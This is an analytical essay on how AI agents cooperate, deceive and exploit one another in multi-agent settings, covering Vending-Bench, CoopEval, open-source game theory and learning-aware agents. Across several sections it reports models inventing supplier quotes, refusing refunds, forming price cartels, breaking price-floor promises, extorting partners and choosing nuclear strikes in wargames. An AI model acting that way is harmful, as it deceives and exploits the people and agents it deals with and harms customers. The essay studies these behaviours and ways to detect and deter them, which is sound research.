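Vending-Bench instructs models to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, so their ruthless play is partly a result of following instructions. Payne's deadline games contained similar pressure. One prompt included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action", and another instructed the players to consider all options because defeat would destroy their country. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight of its deadline games, compared with about one in six of its games without deadlines. Payne attributes the difference mainly to the deadlines, but acknowledges that the design can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' content.

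Such instructions don't produce deception in every model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less price-fixing by Opus 4.8 than by earlier Claude models, and none of the deception found in them. Opus 4.8 also made less money, but a more honest model doesn't always earn less. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 joined price cartels but didn't refuse refunds or invent quotes from suppliers, and it still earned more than Opus 4.7, which did invent quotes.

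In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and the effect nearly vanished once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers paid no less. Anthropic notes that another study, by Imas, Lee and Misra, found that people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed. Bargaining hard may require some idea of the other side's limit, which an instruction doesn't provide.

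An experiment could separate the effect of an instruction to win from the effect of being able to predict a partner. Some agents would receive an instruction to win and others a neutral one, and half of each group would also receive an accurate forecast of their partner's behavior. Exploitation would mean that the forecast caused partners to lose more. If partners lost more under the instruction to win but the forecast made no difference, the instruction made the agents harsher but did not lead them to exploit the forecast.

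### Skilful bargaining and deception

Opus set a high opening price for the lab-grown ruby, which eventually sold for $65. An opening price isn't a factual claim, and buyers could walk away. Charging a desperate rival a high price for chocolate is harsher, but the rival can still see what it is paying. Fable 5 went further when it told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. Researchers can check such a statement against the messages the model had received.

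It is harder to judge whether a promise was sincere. If Sol already planned to undercut the price floor when it made the proposal, the proposal was a trick. If Sol noticed the opportunity only after the others had agreed, it broke a promise that it may have made sincerely. The final price is the same in both cases, so researchers would need to see Sol's reasoning from before the proposal.

A good test for deception is whether an agent acted in order to give its partner a false belief. Looking only for false statements would miss some deception, since the level-2 sender in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game passed for a random player without saying anything untrue. But a move isn't deceptive just because it depends on the partner's ignorance. Ordinary bargainers also hide the lowest price they would accept.

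Researchers could investigate this by asking the agent, before it sends a message, what it expects the partner to believe afterwards. Suppose Hill's agent writes that its wards need 400 boxes. If its records show 250, and it expects Lake's agent to believe the higher figure and order less, the message is deceptive. If it misread the records, the message is a mistake, though Lake may lose just as many gloves. Ackerman found that reasoning models were better at choosing when to lie, which suggests that such expectations already guide some models' choices, at least in a game that rewards lying.

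## What keeps cooperation stable once agents can anticipate each other?

Lake cannot see what Hill's agent expects it to believe, so it needs protection that works even if Hill's agent predicts Lake perfectly and cares only about Hill. The hospitals could change the rules for dealing with each other so that over-ordering no longer gives either one an advantage, or let each agent inspect how the other makes decisions. Lake could also deal only with agents whose developers have trained them to cooperate, though this would protect Lake only as long as the training kept working.

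### Changing the rules

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared four kinds of rule change using the same language models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma, the small traveller's dilemma, the trust game, and a public goods game in which three players each get back half of what they contribute. The prompts left out the games' names and told each model to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

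With no rule change, the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. A May 2024 version of GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. The prompt asked for maximum points in a single round, and defecting is the right way to get them, so we can infer little from this baseline about how the models would behave without that instruction.

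The simplest rule change is to repeat the game with the same partner. After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another, well above the 50 percent at which grim trigger (cooperating until the partner defects, then always defecting) can sustain cooperation under these prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

In the reputation setting, players meet a new partner every round but can see how that partner behaved before. A hospital that Hill cheats may never meet Hill again, so other hospitals have to punish Hill. In one workable strategy, every hospital starts with a good reputation and loses it by over-ordering against a partner with a good reputation. Everyone then over-orders against that hospital, which they can do without harming their own reputations because its reputation is bad. To apply this strategy, an agent has to know which hospital its partner over-ordered against and how that hospital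 had behaved earlier. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two versions, one that showed only the partner's record and one that added the records of its past partners.

Under mediation, players can let a third party act for them according to a published plan. For example, the wholesaler might offer to place both hospitals' orders. If both accept, it orders only what their wards need. If only one accepts, it over-orders for that one. The table shows Hill's points.

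| Hill's choice | Lake delegates | Lake holds back on its own | Lake over-orders on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Hold back on its own | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Over-order on its own | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for Hill than the alternatives, whatever Lake does, so Hill's agent doesn't have to predict what Lake's will do. No mediator can guarantee this in the traveller's dilemma or the trust game, where a player still needs some confidence that the other will delegate.

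Contracts attach payments to actions. Suppose the hospitals agree that whoever over-orders pays the other 3 points. If Lake holds back, Hill gets 3 by holding back and 5 − 3 = 2 by over-ordering. If Lake over-orders, Hill gets 0 + 3 = 3 by holding back and 1 by over-ordering, because the two payments cancel out. Holding back is now best in both cases, and if both hospitals hold back, neither pays anything. Any payment above 2 points would work.

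Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four rule changes can support full cooperation in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the proof assumes that players see the whole history. The models saw only the last three rounds. The proof for that version is weaker because it allows players to threaten punishments they would not want to carry out.

The next table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero percent is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the published average payoffs.

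| Rule change | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | All four | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% | not run |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% | not run |
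| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% | 100% |

Only contracts did well in every game. Repeated play worked about as well in the two best-known two-player games but recovered only about a third of the gain in the others. In the public goods game, a player who punishes one free rider by no longer contributing also hurts the third player. In the traveller's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often undercut their partner in the first round, so there was little cooperation to protect.

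The poor results for reputation are harder to explain. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet. This could be a failure to credit good behaviour, but it may also partly reflect a general loss of trust as the game went on, because partners without a record appear only in the first round, before anyone has cheated. Extra information about past partners made cooperation rarer, although in theory it lets a player tell punishment from cheating.

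### Why selection can help or hurt

The last column of the table comes from a simulation that starts with equal shares of all six models and has users gradually switch to the ones that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues could not run it for reputation because partners changed every round, so there were no fixed pairings to compare.

Without a rule change, GPT-4o's partners exploited its cooperation, and it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. Users therefore abandoned it, and the small gains in the baseline disappeared because they had come mostly from GPT-4o.

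With mediation, selection again removed GPT-4o, but for the opposite reason. GPT-4o often failed to delegate, and a sensible mediator holds back only when everyone has delegated. GPT-4o achieved 24 percent of the possible gain, while Claude and the two Gemini versions achieved 85 to 87 percent. It sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Once such players became rare, the rest could cooperate almost all the time. Repetition worked similarly, because models that reciprocate earn most when they meet each other.

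These results show that the rules can reward cooperation among the models tested. But the simulation only reshuffles six existing models, so it can't produce an agent built to find a weakness in the rules, like the imitator that gives every other round and fools the Bayesian Reciprocator. Tewolde and colleagues leave the study of agents built for these games to future work.

### What contracts and mediators require

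A contract needs an enforcer who can observe what the players do and enforce the payments. If Hill quietly buys extra gloves from a second wholesaler, someone enforcing a contract about orders from the first won't see it. Mediation needs a third party that both hospitals trust, and neither hospital can be allowed to place another order after delegating. Promises can't replace a contract or a mediator. The hospitals' agents can already exchange messages, but in a single round a hospital still does better by over-ordering, whatever they have promised.

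Players also have to agree on a good contract. In the experiment, the models wrote and voted on the proposals, and one well-designed proposal was often enough. But a contract can also transfer points in the wrong direction. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if everyone defects. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points from full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Its results varied widely across the three repetitions, so a few bad agreements may account for the low average.

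Enforcement also protects agreements that harm outsiders. With an enforceable contract, the price floor in Vending-Bench Arena would have held, and customers would have paid higher prices.

### Agents that read each other's code

Agents may be able to cooperate without an enforcer if each can read the program the other will run. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

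The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both hospitals submit it, each gets 3 points even in a single round. If Hill submits anything else, Lake's CliqueBot defects and Hill gets at most 1. However, CliqueBot defects even against a copy of itself that has one extra space in the code.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is less brittle. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit it.

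Two copies of an agent that cooperates only if it can prove its counterpart will cooperate do cooperate with each other, provided they search long enough for a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) proved this in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, despite the apparent endless regress of each copy's choice depending on the other's. They used Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both copies cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find that proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both copies cooperate, and the copies find that proof and act on it.

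*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which eight such programs competed in a population. The population reached full cooperation from every starting mixture sampled. Under a different assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, about 96 percent did. Defectors could invade a population of unconditional cooperators, but no program in the set earned more against DupocBot than DupocBot earned against itself.

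Full access to a partner's code is rare in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues also gave the programs only partial information about each other. More information generally led to more cooperation. But they proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, Hill could show Lake its agent's instructions on Monday and change them on Tuesday. A language model's behaviour also depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a plan.

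Even readable programs are hard to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that the top finishers in a 2013 open-source tournament ignored their opponents' code because analysing it had proved so fragile. The paper proposes strategies written in ordinary prose for a language model to interpret. Language models may also be better at analysing code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84 percent of the time, even with all the names in the code scrambled.

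That skill is useful, but the question leaves out what a cautious partner most needs to know. The answer would be "yes" for both an unconditional cooperator and a grim-trigger player. One program in Duclaux and colleagues' simulation uses a similar test, cooperating with any program that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. A second program passes this test and then defects against the first.

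Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the open model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other, and revise them over ten rounds. They told some copies to avoid deception and exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. In a simulated population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either type could take over and remain stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their score displaced both.

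Agents may not need to read code exactly if their behaviour is linked closely enough. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies players whose adjustable settings also affect what the other player does. It shows that selfish learning switches from defection towards cooperation once this link is strong enough. With the hospitals' payoffs, the strength required depends on how often the agents already hold back. Suppose that each percentage point Hill's agent adds to its own chance of holding back adds r points to Lake's. If both agents almost always over-order, Hill gains 4r units for every 1 it loses, so it benefits when r is above 1/4. If both almost always hold back, Hill gains 3r units for every 2 it loses, so r has to be above 2/3. A link between 1/4 and 2/3 could therefore start a move towards cooperation but not complete it.

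### Learning with the partner's learning in mind

Agents that can't read each other can still influence each other's learning. An ordinary learning agent treats its partner's current strategy as fixed and adjusts its own to increase its own reward. Two such agents usually learn to defect.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced an alternative called LOLA. If V₁ is the agent's expected payoff and θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' strategies, an ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent raises

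V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step its partner is about to take to raise its own payoff. That step depends on θ₁, and the LOLA agent takes this into account. If Hill's agent rewards restraint, for instance, Lake's next update will make restraint more likely. An ordinary learner ignores this benefit, while a LOLA agent counts it. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts, pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

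Like a level-1 player, a LOLA agent treats its partner as less strategic than itself, in this case as an ordinary learner. When two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong about their partner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), learning-aware agents facing ordinary learners learned strategies that closely resembled Press and Dyson's extortion. Surprisingly, extortion can be a step towards cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed how in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using small neural networks that played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma.

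The researchers first trained an agent against many different simple programs, each with its own fixed probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agent did not know which program it was facing, so it learned to work this out during the game and adapt. They then stopped training this agent and trained a second one against it. Because the first agent adapted to its opponent, the second learned to extort it by pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms. Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, training reinforced the change, and both became cooperative.

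Two extorters with fixed rules end up in mutual defection, but these agents could also adapt. Each responded to incentives itself and could exploit a partner that did the same.

Agents also learned to cooperate without these separate stages, when they played half their games against each other and half against the simple programs. But when Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start of each game who their partner was, they learned to defect. Agents that trained only with each other also learned to defect. This is probably because neither group had to learn to adapt during a game, so no partner could gain by influencing them. More information about the partner prevented cooperation here, although it made cooperation possible in the open-source games.

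This route to cooperation depends on each agent being vulnerable to the other's influence. In the second stage, when only one agent could shape the other, it extorted its partner. Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same with their language-model shaper in the prisoner's dilemma. If only Hill's agent has learned to influence its partner, Lake can expect to be exploited. The cooperative result also comes from small networks in a single two-player game. Weis and colleagues did not test the mechanism on language models, though it is plausible for them because they adapt to what they read during a conversation.

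### Incentives or a cooperative disposition?

All these routes reward cooperation. Under the rule changes in *CoopEval*, the models mostly justified their choices by citing their own payoffs and equilibrium play, so their cooperation should end in a round that everyone knows is the last.

A cooperative disposition could survive that round, but the partner may not share it. How much the agent then loses depends on whether its cooperation is conditional. Against a partner that defects in all ten weeks of the hospital example, a tit-for-tat agent scores only 1 point less than it would by defecting throughout, while an unconditional cooperator earns 0 and its partner earns 50. If the partner defects only in the last week, the two agents score the same.

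Training agents to be cooperative has other drawbacks. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this depends on developers and users choosing to do it, and developers already differ widely in how cooperative their models are. An agent that cooperates at its owner's expense may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent has duties to the person it represents. A purchasing agent shouldn't split the difference if a better deal is available, and an agent with access to someone's bank account shouldn't give money away without permission.

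These are good arguments against unconditional generosity, but they don't show that incentives are enough. Contracts can't cover actions that nobody observes, and many dealings are too small to justify a mediator. A disposition to cooperate conditionally would help most in these cases. If partners can recognise it, it can also benefit the agent that has it, as honesty benefits a trustee when the investor knows about it. The hospitals would do best to use enforceable rules for large orders and conditionally cooperative agents for dealings the rules don't cover.

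### Understanding a partner and manipulating one

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, argue that many of the skills needed for cooperation are also useful for coercion. An agent has to understand what its partner wants to find a deal that suits both, but it can use the same knowledge to find the partner's weaknesses. An agent that learns to recognise honest messages also learns how to make a dishonest one convincing, and the ability to make binding promises also lets it make credible threats. Separating the two is difficult because some cooperation depends on coercion. The 3-point payment in the hospitals' contract, for example, is a punishment that both have accepted in advance.

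Dafoe and colleagues are nevertheless fairly optimistic about improvements that reach everyone. They suggest that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides make them, as when two chess players train equally hard, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This is plausible for Hill and Lake if both upgrade. If only Hill does, its gains in coercive skill aren't cancelled, so Lake can't take reassurance from the argument. The argument is also weaker for skills that destroy value instead of transferring it, though Dafoe and colleagues think deterrence often limits the damage.

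One question is whether researchers can build environments that test an AI agent's disposition to coerce. If a model will deal with weaker partners, the test should include them, since a model that cooperates with its equals may do so only because they can retaliate. The test should also report what those partners earn, because a ranking based on a model's own points counts taking more than its share as success. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning achieved 114 percent of the cooperative gain under contracts. Full cooperation already gives the players the highest possible total, so a model can exceed 100 percent only if some partner gets less than its share.

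A better measure would compare what a weak partner earns from the new model with what it earns from a model of its own strength, in the same game with the same goods. Evaluators could repeat the comparison in a known last round, and with a partner that never retaliates, to see whether the model's restraint depends on the threat of punishment. They would also have to disguise the test because, as Duclaux and colleagues note, testing deters opportunism only if a program can't distinguish the test from the real interaction.

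Hill or its supplier is better placed to run these tests than Lake, whose agent can at most watch for results that its model of Hill didn't predict. Complaints from the losing side probably won't reveal the problem either, because the people with weaker agents in *Project Deal* hardly noticed it.
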